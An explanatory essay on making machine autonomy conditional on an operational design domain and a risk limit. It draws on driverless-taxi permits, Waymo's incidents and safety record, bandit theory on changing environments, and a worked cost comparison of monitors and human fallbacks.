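# Making the autonomy of machines depend on stable conditions and acceptable risk

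## What it means to delegate decisions on conditions

Conditional delegation means letting a machine decide for itself only while stated conditions hold. When a condition fails, a person or a simpler controller takes over, or the machine stops safely. Engineers and regulators apply the idea to aircraft, medical devices, trading systems, software agents and, most visibly, driverless taxis.

In March 2025 Zoox, a company that builds driverless taxis, had permission to test them without a safety driver in Foster City, California, and in part of San Francisco. The permission covered all hours, clear weather, light rain and fog, and speeds up to 45 miles per hour in San Francisco, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' public list, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). If light rain turns into a downpour while a taxi is driving in the permitted area, the taxi is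 no longer within the conditions of its permission and must stop or call for help. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, worked under a similar arrangement when it won California's first permit of this kind in 2018. Its cars could handle fog and light rain, and they would stop and contact the company's support staff in situations they could not interpret, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported.

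### The parts of a grant

Someone has to grant the authority, and California's rules involve two grants, the second within the limits of the first. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for putting driverless cars into regular service, the department issues a permit to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then hands control of each car to its software, trip by trip.

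The software in a driverless car performs only the "dynamic driving task", which in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing destinations or scheduling trips. Decision authority over that task means both the right and the technical ability to choose and carry out an action without asking first. A system may have technical access that exceeds its authorization, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and a written restriction works only if procedures and technical controls enforce it. California tries to prevent this mismatch at the design stage by requiring the manufacturer to certify that it has designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside the conditions it has listed.

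Those listed conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, make up the operational design domain (ODD), and permission to operate depends on them. It also depends on a risk limit. California sets no numerical limit, but the department must be satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

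A condition is of little use if nobody checks it, so a grant of autonomy also needs a monitor. In California, a manufacturer of self-driving cars must explain how it will identify weather bad enough to require a stop. If the cars have no driver on board, the manufacturer must also continuously monitor each vehicle's status and communication link.

The fallback can take several forms under the same rules. A person in the car or at a remote station may take over the driving. The software may bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. It may also keep driving until the car reaches a place where it can stop safely. Some remote staff, called "remote assistants", only supply information, advice or a revised goal while the software keeps driving.

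The last part, which people easily forget, is the rule for restoring authority. After the department restricts a permit, the manufacturer submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the department lifts the restriction once satisfied. The European regulation applies a restoration rule to individual vehicles by letting a car with both manual and fully automated modes switch between them only at a standstill.

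The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, after three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol rolling roadblock (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard", which California rules define as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The order stands until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), although the order covered only California.

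The episode shows why the two grants need each other. The onboard checks did not keep the cars out of the closure, so the outer grantor withdrew only their authority to drive on freeways. That withdrawal took days, while the cars had to decide within seconds.

### Hazard, risk and feedback

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a road crew working in a closed lane. Probability is how likely the harm is over some stretch of time or distance, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines the two. The simplest way is to multiply them and add up the results over all the possible harms:

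risk = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

In an invented example, each trip carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 scrape, which is an expected harm of 50 cents. Each trip also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a death. If a death counts as $10 million of harm, that adds a dollar of expected harm, so the rarer event carries twice the risk.

The European regulation distinguishes harm caused by a malfunction, such as a dead sensor, from harm that occurs while every part works as built, for instance when fog or low sun keeps the system from detecting a pedestrian. A monitor that checks only whether the car's components are working will not detect the fog.

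Uncertainty differs from risk in that it concerns how far off the estimate itself may be. A gambler tossing a fair coin and one tossing a bent coin for the first time may both put the chance of heads at one half, but only the first has good reason to trust that estimate.

In a feedback loop, a device measures something, acts on it, and then measures the result. A thermostat, the standard example, switches the heating on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum, and the heating changes its next reading. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, classes the thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because it follows an explicit procedure toward a fixed set of goals and its readings need no interpretation. Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment.

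Conditional delegation concerns what a machine is permitted to do, not what it is able to do. It adds a second feedback loop around the machine's own. In a self-driving taxi, the inner loop measures the road and adjusts the steering, while the outer loop measures the conditions and the risk and changes who or what is in charge.

### The rule

Let e(t) stand for the state of the environment at time t, E for the set of permitted states, r(t) for the estimated risk of letting the system carry on, and L for the limit. Then:

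if e(t) ∈ E and r(t) ≤ L, the system may act;
otherwise, the fallback acts.

For the taxi, e(t) consists of the location, road type, rain and light. E is the set of combinations the permit allows. Both E and L must be set before the car goes out, because limits that could be changed whenever they were inconvenient would not restrict the car.

Delegation requires both that e(t) is in E and that r(t) does not exceed L. California's definition of fallback similarly has two triggers, departure from the ODD and a vehicle failure that keeps the software from driving reliably. When a sensor fails on a dry, familiar street, e(t) is still in E, but r(t) should rise above L.

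The formula has two problems. It depends on the true state of the world, but a car has only measurements, which may be late or wrong. A taxi that cannot tell heavy rain from light will keep driving outside E while its monitor shows no problem. The formula also returns authority to the car as soon as both tests pass again, so control would switch back and forth every few seconds if the rain hovered around the limit. A designer can prevent this by making the condition for return stricter than the condition for staying, for example by requiring ten minutes of light rain before the trip resumes.

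In practice, delegation is also less binary than the formula. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a graduated response for systems that run business operations. When a measurement crosses a hard threshold, the system's range of permitted actions shrinks. If the breaches persist, a conservative policy takes over, and if high risk continues, a person must authorize each commitment. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly argues that a driverless car should continue in a degraded mode after some faults, while after others it needs only enough capability left to stop safely.

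Another refinement is to set conditions for each action. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), which concerns AI agents, an action is open to the agent only if it passes four tests, covering its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent proceeds with actions inside that set, must ask about those at its boundary, and must refer the matter upward or abstain when an action falls outside it. Because the tests often rest on uncertain judgements, they require more confidence for more severe actions. Permissions can also shrink selectively. In the scheme of *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may lose the authority to execute but keep the authority to analyse and recommend.

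### Approvals, levels and licences

Delegating decisions on conditions differs from having a person approve every action. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) distinguishes authorization, which settles what is permissible under a rule, from approval, which affirms one concrete request. Conditional delegation rests on authorization. The grantor judges the rule beforehand, and the machine then acts under it thousands of times. A car has to work this way because steering corrections happen within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to approve each one. Even when there is time for approval, reviewers need information, competence and a practical ability to refuse, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats routine approval without real scrutiny as a weak safeguard.

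A conditional grant can still include human approval. Under the European regulation, an operator on board or at a remote station may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle stands still.

Conditional delegation also differs from a fixed level of automation. The classic scale of these levels, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten steps. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of turning it over to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it informs the person in time to stop it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone.

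The car industry uses the levels of SAE International, an engineering society, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Levels 3 and 4 already contain conditions. At Level 3, the system drives within a limited domain and a person must take over on request. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a snowstorm beginning. At Level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

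So a level specifies who is responsible for the fallback, but not whether the conditions hold at this moment. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the text of the standard, explains that the levels refer to each party's designed role, not necessarily to its actual performance. The level also doesn't determine the size of E. Waymo's and Nuro's driverless cars are both Level 4, but on the DMV's 2025 list, Waymo could deploy its cars in all rain and fog and at all speeds, while Nuro was limited to fair weather, light rain, light to moderate fog and 25 to 35 miles per hour.

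A more skilled system does not necessarily have more authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that keeps online services running, ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. A crude controller allowed to carry out one pre-approved repair can have more authority than a sophisticated diagnostic system allowed only to read data.

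Delegating decisions on conditions also differs from granting a one-time licence. A person who passes a driving test once may then drive in fog, at night or after a bad night's sleep, because the law leaves drivers to judge when they should stay at home. A certificate for a machine can work in the same way, but this is risky because the assumptions behind it may stop being true. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, describes how a system that once met the threshold for acceptable risk can later fail to meet it. An accident may expose a hidden fault, the owner may move the system into a new setting, or engineers may connect it to other equipment whose timing differs from what the designers assumed. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) raises the same concern about drones, whose safety cases usually reflect what engineers understood at design time.

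A monitor can make the certificate depend on current conditions. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), tests establish a bound on the failure rate for a defined range of disturbances, and an onboard monitor triggers a stopping manoeuvre when the weather goes beyond that range. California's permit is a hybrid because it has no expiry date, like a one-time licence, but the department can reduce the permitted area, hours or fleet size, or require a person in the car.

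### Familiar surroundings and tolerable risk

The rule has one test for whether the surroundings are as expected and another for whether the risk is tolerable. The results often agree, but either test can fail while the other passes.

An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, can fail the test of acceptable risk even when conditions are stable. Smith notes that these pumps are beginning to judge whether a requested dose is dangerous, which clinicians used to do. Even on an ordinary ward, with a common drug and a patient much like thousands of others in the pump's data, a wrong answer could kill. If the hospital has set its limit for unreviewed doses low enough, the decision belongs to a clinician however familiar the case. Familiar equipment can do harm, and Smith cites 56,000 recorded incidents with infusion pumps in the United States from 2005 to 2009, including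 deaths. If the patient is on several pumps at once, the data may not cover that combination, in which case the test of stable conditions fails as well.

The stakes can also change while the setting stays the same. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) contrasts a system that drafts a safety-critical update with one that releases it to patients. The software and the device may be identical in both cases, but a reviewer can catch an error in a draft before it reaches patients.

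Sifakis uses a soccer-playing robot as an example of a machine in fast-changing surroundings, and it can also illustrate the opposite case. If its designers tested it only on indoor carpet, wet grass is outside E. But if the robot is small and slow, the worst likely result of playing there is a lost match. Under the formal rule, it would still have to leave the field. Its owner could reasonably find that wasteful and widen E for games of this kind.

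The first test is needed as well as the risk test because r(t) is an estimate, and most of the experience behind it comes from inside E. A taxi company can count collisions per million miles on streets like those in its tests. It has no such count for a dust storm, and the software may report a low risk merely because nothing in its data resembles one. Unlike a taxi moving at 45 miles per hour, the soccer robot avoids this problem because its weight and speed, which are the same on grass as on carpet, limit the harm it can do.

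## What counts as a stable environment

A designer must define "stable" to decide which conditions belong in E, the set of permitted states. Engineers, statisticians and psychologists use the word in at least five senses, and an environment can be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

### Five meanings of "stable"

Statisticians call a process stationary when the probabilities behind it do not change, even if individual outcomes vary. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) gives the example of a payoff that is 0 or 1 with equal chance in every round. The expected payoff is constant, but over T rounds the payoff switches between the two values (T − 1)/2 times on average, or about 31 times in 64 rounds. A monitor that treated each switch as a change in the environment would raise false alarms in about half the rounds.

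A weaker requirement is that change be slow or bounded. Traffic in a growing city is not stationary, but a system that keeps learning may be able to keep up with it.

How similar an environment is to the test conditions depends on the particular machine's history as well as on the surroundings. A monsoon downpour that arrives at four every afternoon is very regular, but it is still unfamiliar to a car that has driven only in Arizona. Conditions in a burning building may be familiar to a rescue drone that has trained in swirling smoke, even though they change quickly.

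Daniel Kahneman made his name documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied its successes among firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on when to trust an expert's hunch. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what one can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse. There are no such signs for the future price of a single stock, because the current price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

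Even quick feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

The last meaning concerns the machine itself. A nudged pendulum swings back to rest, while a broomstick balanced on a palm falls over unless the hand keeps moving. Control engineers study this property as Lyapunov stability. The pendulum is stable and the broomstick unstable whether the room is still or draughty, so a designer cannot use this kind of stability to judge whether the surroundings are familiar.

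For decisions about granting a machine autonomy, it is most useful to call an environment stable when its present conditions resemble those of the machine's design and tests, and change no faster than those did. The environment's statistics don't have to stay constant. Valid cues and accurate feedback matter earlier, when engineers decide whether the machine could have learned the task at all.

### A budget for change

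The mathematics of bounded change comes from a gambling problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the machine just played. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let those averages move from round to round and add up the movements. If μₖ(t) is the average payoff of machine k in round t, the variation over T rounds is:

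variation = Σ maxₖ |μₖ(t+1) − μₖ(t)|, summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The variation budget, V, is an upper limit on the total change in the machines' averages. Each step adds to that total the size of the largest change in any one machine's average.

In the paper's small example, 64 rounds are split into four blocks of 16. In each block, one randomly chosen machine has an average payoff of 0.75 and the others average 0.5. When the better machine changes, one average falls by 0.25 and another rises by 0.25, which adds 0.25 to the sum. This can happen at most three times, so the total never exceeds 0.75, within the budget of 1. The best available payoff is 0.75 in every round, so a measure that tracked only that payoff would show no change even when the best machine changed. This is a good reason to track all the machines.

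The gambler's regret is the shortfall against someone who always knew the best machine. When the averages never change, good strategies keep regret to the order of √T. Under a variation budget, Besbes and colleagues prove that the worst case is larger, of the order of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a given number of machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let the good machine change every D rounds, and let its advantage be about 1/√D, which is too small to detect reliably in D noisy rounds.
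2. The gambler then loses about D × 1/√D = √D in each block. There are T/D blocks, so the total loss is about T/√D.
3. Shorter blocks would cost the gambler more, but each change uses up about 1/√D of the budget, so T/D changes use about T/D^(3/2).
4. Setting that equal to V gives D = (T/V)^(2/3), and a loss of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Dividing by T gives a worst-case loss per round of about (V/T)^(1/3). If V stays fixed while the run becomes eight times longer, this loss halves. If V grows in proportion to T, it never shrinks. For a learner, "slow enough" therefore means that the average change per round has to fall towards zero.

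Besbes and colleagues also found a strategy that comes close to this limit. It divides time into blocks and starts learning from scratch in each one. Longer blocks average out more noise but include more outdated observations. The strategy requires V in advance, which an engineer rarely knows. For a related measure of change, *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) showed that a learner can adapt optimally without knowing the number of significant shifts in advance.

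The budget is less useful for safety than for profit. Fifty drops of 0.01 use as much of it as a single drop of 0.5, but a car may cope with the small drops and crash after the large one. A safety engineer would also want a limit on the largest single drop. Regret adds up losses over many rounds, so the average can be good even if one round kills someone.

### The stable-world principle

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, uses stability to decide when to rely on algorithms. His "stable-world principle" is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. It appears in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book. In The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he gave chess and Go as examples of stable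 problems. For unstable problems, such as predicting a coronavirus, he advised people to "keep your hands off complex algorithms" and pick out one or two important cues. In an interview in Fractal's *human decision making in the time of growing automation*, this becomes a rule for delegation. Anyone offered an AI application should check whether it will work in a stable or an uncertain situation, and solve the problem themselves if the situation is uncertain.

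Chess is stable because its rules never change. It has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, according to Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017) in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, so nobody can calculate the best move by going through them all. A program can still learn to play well, because practice games follow the same rules as real ones. It cannot practise for an epidemic in this way, because the virus mutates and people change their behaviour.

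Gigerenzer's main evidence is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu-related doctor visits from web searches. Its engineers chose 45 search terms from 50 million. The model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak, which began in March 2009 and peaked in October. The engineers then raised the number of terms to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks, partly because people who were just curious about the flu also searched for it. Google closed the service in 2015.

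*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, compared Flu Trends with a "recency" rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. Over all the weeks from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38. Predicting zero every week would have given an error of about 1.8 points. The comparison somewhat favored the rule because it used the final official figures, which include revisions made after first publication. With the initial figures, where they existed, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Flu Trends. A regression with two adjustable numbers did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

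Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts the result but attributes it to the recency rule's adaptability rather than its simplicity. If the average level of flu suddenly doubles, a model with the old average built in will predict too low every week until someone repairs it. The recency rule will be wrong once, then start from the new level the next week. A complex model could also adapt, and some simple rules do not, such as "always predict the long-run average". The recency rule also fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, it will always predict half the true number. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) answered their critics with a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic.

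Castle's objection seems right, and it changes the advice. Before trusting an algorithm in an unstable setting, one should find out how quickly it corrects itself after a shift and whether its errors in the meantime are acceptable, as an error of a few points in a flu forecast usually is.

Kahneman and Klein point to another limit on Gigerenzer's advice, citing a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in 65. Formulas did well where cues were weak because they applied the cues consistently. Weak cues can persist for years, as they do in predicting which borrowers will default, so poor predictability alone is no reason to keep a decision from an algorithm. Kahneman and Klein would use an algorithm only if, among other conditions, changing circumstances were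 unlikely to make it obsolete.

A more recent reply to Gigerenzer is that AI systems now cope with many situations absent from their training data. Flu Trends was a weighted sum of search terms, so its failure is weak evidence about the neural networks of 2026. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that a model may handle some inputs that differ from its training data. Their own test case is software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Driverless cars have also moved beyond the fair weather in which companies first tested them. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, could still object that most tests took place in sunny California and Arizona, but Waymo's California permit covers all rain and fog.

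However, Dario and colleagues add that a model can fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data, and some of Waymo's cars still drove into the freeway construction closure. Familiarity is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed. The reply justifies enlarging E once tests have shown that a system copes with new conditions, but not dropping it, because nobody can yet list in advance the unfamiliar situations in which a model will do well.

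### The operational design domain

Engineers write down the conditions they have designed for and treat the surroundings as stable enough while those conditions hold. They seldom measure stability directly. The set of conditions is called the operational design domain, an idea that began in the car industry and that aviation has since adopted. Dario and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to single AI components, with conditions that include limits on environment, geography and time of day.

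A description of a stable environment starts with quantities that the whole vehicle can measure, such as position, speed and weather. For a component that sees only images, engineers must translate these into properties of the image. If the component has to detect a runway, for example, they can use the aircraft's position to work out where the runway should appear in the image and what shape it should have. They can also set ranges for brightness and contrast, and check whether the training images cover those ranges. For a software agent, the description would list tools and data instead of road and weather conditions.

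The translation is never complete. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write a full specification of the task. An engineer can easily write "daylight, visibility above five kilometres", but would find it hard to describe every acceptable picture of a runway. A model may therefore fail even in conditions well inside its domain. The domain's boundary marks where performance may begin to fall, but danger does not necessarily begin there. A list of permitted values also gives little information about how fast they may change. A car permitted to drive in both sunshine and fog may still have trouble when it passes from one to the other within seconds.

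The usual list also leaves out the people in the car and the condition of the car itself. China's standard *GB/T 45312-2025* (2025) adds both, and uses the broader term "operational design condition". A summary by 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, a motoring account on the Chinese portal Sina, describes three groups of conditions:

- The environment includes road types, potholes, ruts and gravel, traffic lights, manhole covers and temporary construction equipment. The standard grades the weather in numbers. Level 1 visibility, for instance, runs from 200 to 500 metres.
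- The driver's attention, posture and seat belt count wherever the system may need a person to take over.
- The vehicle must check its own speed and acceleration, and the health of parts such as its sensors and high-definition map.

For each item, the manufacturer declares "allowed" or "not allowed". If a condition is allowed, the system must keep recognising it and driving normally. If not, the system must refuse to switch on, or hand over control or stop safely. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology seeks public opinion* (2025) reported that China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 that would likewise let driver-assistance systems switch on only under their designed operating conditions.

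Adding the driver makes sense because the same road can be safe for a car with an alert driver and unsafe for one with a sleeping driver. But it stretches the word "environment", because e(t) in the formula for conditional delegation would have to describe the driver and the car as well as the road.

### Three hard cases

Meteorologists may understand winter storms very well. The storms' statistics may stay the same from decade to decade, and forecasters get feedback every day. Their cues are mostly good, though Kahneman and Klein note that they predict temperature and rain better than hail. None of this helps a taxi whose software has never driven through such a storm. If the taxi is permitted to drive only in light rain, the storm is outside E, however predictable it is. If the company tests its taxis in storms and finds the risk below its limit, it can add storms to E, even though the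 weather will be as rough as before. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about poker, which they count as a highly regular environment because skill reliably improves a player's bets, although any single hand may lose.

A quiet road with a sofa lying across one lane presents the opposite problem. The road type, weather, light and speed are all on the list, so the car is inside its operational design domain, and the road's average conditions have hardly changed over a month. But the road is no longer stable for this car, and checking the domain alone will not detect that. Researchers would call the sofa a semantic shift, a change in what the scene contains, whereas dusk or a dirty lens produces a covariate shift, a change in how the scene looks. A longer list helps to some extent, as the Chinese standard's entry for temporary construction equipment is relevant to closures like the one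 Waymo's cars entered, but no list can name everything that might fall off a truck. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise. A car needs a monitor to do this, and how soon the monitor can detect a change is a separate statistical problem.

An opponent who changes tactics in response to the system undermines the measurements. Fraudsters who learn which payments a bank's software blocks will start making different payments. Data from before deployment describe people who had not yet encountered the system. Besbes and colleagues assume that payoffs do not change in response to the gambler's choices, so their guarantee does not cover opponents who adapt. Schraagen quotes an argument that AI depends on large-scale data and stable collective judgements, which are both hard to find in war. Kahneman and Klein, however, list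 warfare among the environments that are uncertain but regular. The two views are compatible, since an experienced commander may have learned cues that are absent from a model's peacetime training data.

Chess players, like fraudsters, adapt to the program they face, but they can only make legal moves, and the program can practise against all kinds of opponents beforehand. A bank can make fraud detection more like chess by restricting what a payment may do and by hiring people to attack the software before release. Without such tests, a fraud filter may do well in its first month only because fraudsters have not yet found a way past it.

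## Should autonomy depend on stability?

The case for taking authority away from a machine when its surroundings change rests on four premises:

1. Tests show how well a system performs only in conditions like those of the tests.
2. In other conditions the system makes more errors, or nobody knows how many it makes.
3. A monitor can notice the change in time.
4. A fallback is available that does better than the system in the new conditions.

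The first premise needs a way to decide which conditions are alike, and the operational design domain provides a rough one. The second needs evidence from outside the domain, where companies have little experience. The third needs a measurable sign of the change and enough time to act on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

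Supporting the fourth premise requires comparing the machine with the fallback in the bad conditions, including any harm caused by switching. A remote operator may be an excellent driver but still do badly with two seconds' notice. The third and fourth premises therefore depend on the particular monitor and fallback, while the first two concern what anyone can learn from testing.

### What a safety record covers

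Waymo's record is a good test of the first premise because it is long and favourable. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%.

An independent study found a similar pattern in a smaller sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so the researchers judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28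 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

Waymo chose where its cars drive, and a company could improve its figures by choosing quiet streets. To account for this, Waymo's analysts use human crash data from the same counties and give more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the analysts cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. They also raise the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human benchmark would have to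 be more than five times too high to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers would on the same city streets. It provides no evidence about snow, because the cities in the data get almost none, or about freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and suspended them from May to late July 2026, before the ban that November. The 82% figure doesn't support dropping the conditions on autonomy, because Waymo achieved it while operating under them.

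The machine can also change while the streets stay the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its mileage. Versions no longer in use drove some of the 271 million miles. The first premise should therefore cover the system as well as its surroundings, since a large software update can make old tests less relevant, just as a new city can.

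The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because Waymo has no reliable mileage figures for sober and attentive ones. It is the right comparison for estimating how a robotaxi service changes the number of injuries in a city, but it is less useful for deciding whether the car should fall back on a trained remote operator in fog.

Even so, the record is a reason not to withdraw authority lightly. If a regulator took the cars off city streets and average human drivers drove the same miles instead, the rates above imply about three more injury crashes per million miles.

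### What happens outside the tests

The second premise makes two claims, that errors rise in unfamiliar conditions and that their rate may be unknown. Some evidence supports the first. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because a software fault could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. A month later Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road-safety regulator, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. *Assured autonomy* also describes an earlier Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let cars pass stopped school buses.

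These incidents show that the failures happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate, one would also need to know how many emergency scenes the cars handled properly. It is unclear how far such scenes fell outside the conditions the companies had tested, since a car can fail in familiar conditions too.

Overall crash figures are a poor way to find out, because a rare condition hardly affects them. Suppose, as an invented example, that one mile in a thousand passes an emergency scene, and that on those miles Waymo's cars have ten times the average human rate of injury crashes. Over 271 million miles, this would produce about 10 injury crashes out of roughly 180. Removing them all would increase the 82% reduction by only one percentage point. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching it does not appear in the crash figures.

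The claim that the error rate is unknown supports a weaker conclusion, because an unknown rate may be low. *Assured autonomy* argues for caution because rare conditions can account for most of the harm to society, so a system that is almost always safe may still not be safe enough. This is a sound reason to avoid an untested risk when the alternative's risk is known and acceptable, but the alternative may be just as untested. If nobody has measured how remote operators perform in a dust storm, not knowing how the software performs there is no reason to prefer them. The risk of stopping is often easier to assess, though stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous.

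### Comparing the costs

Even if a machine makes more errors in unstable conditions, it shouldn't necessarily lose its authority. People also perform worse in those conditions, so the machine may still do better. The argument for making autonomy depend on stability works only if the machine does better in stable conditions and the fallback does better in unstable ones.

An example with invented numbers makes the comparison exact. Conditions are unstable 5% of the time, and the losses, in any unit of harm, are per million decisions:

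| Who decides | Stable conditions (95%) | Unstable conditions (5%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 1 | 30 | 2.45 |
| Always people | 4 | 10 | 4.30 |

The machine is the better choice if one of them must decide everything, although more than 60% of its losses come from the unstable 5%. Under a conditional rule, the machine decides until a monitor raises an alarm, and then people do. The monitor misses 20% of unstable cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of stable ones. The average loss has four parts:

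- Stable, no alarm, machine decides: 0.95 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.931
- Stable, false alarm, people decide: 0.95 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.076
- Unstable, alarm, people decide: 0.05 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.400
- Unstable, no alarm, machine decides: 0.05 × 0.20 × 30 = 0.300

The total loss is about 1.71, which is 30% below the loss from always using the machine. A perfect monitor would reduce it to 1.45, so this imperfect one achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction. Almost a third of its alarms are false, but they add little to the total because each one raises the loss only from 1 to 4.

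The result depends heavily on what happens after the alarm. The figure of 10 assumes that people who take over do as well as people who were in charge all along. If they have to take over suddenly and lose 40 instead, the third part rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the total to about 2.91. The conditional rule is then worse than leaving the machine in charge. To find the break-even point, let F be the loss when people take over in unstable conditions. The rule beats the machine if what it saves on true alarms exceeds what it wastes on false ones:

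0.05 × 0.80 × (30 − F) > 0.95 × 0.02 × (4 − 1)

The rule helps as long as F is below about 28.6, and does harm above that. It therefore still helps when people do almost three times as badly after a sudden takeover as they would have done in continuous control.

The best option also depends on how often conditions are unstable. With the original figures, the conditional rule is the best of the three options when conditions are unstable between about 0.4% and 42% of the time. Below that range, the losses from false alarms exceed the losses that true alarms prevent. Above it, the monitor misses so many unstable cases that people should keep control throughout.

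In the same example, a machine could get worse in unstable conditions without becoming worse than people. If its loss there were 8 instead of 30, the overall loss would be 1.35 if the machine were always used and about 1.49 under the conditional rule. Withdrawing the machine's authority would therefore be a mistake, even though its errors would rise eightfold, as the second premise implies.

### Machines that take over in emergencies

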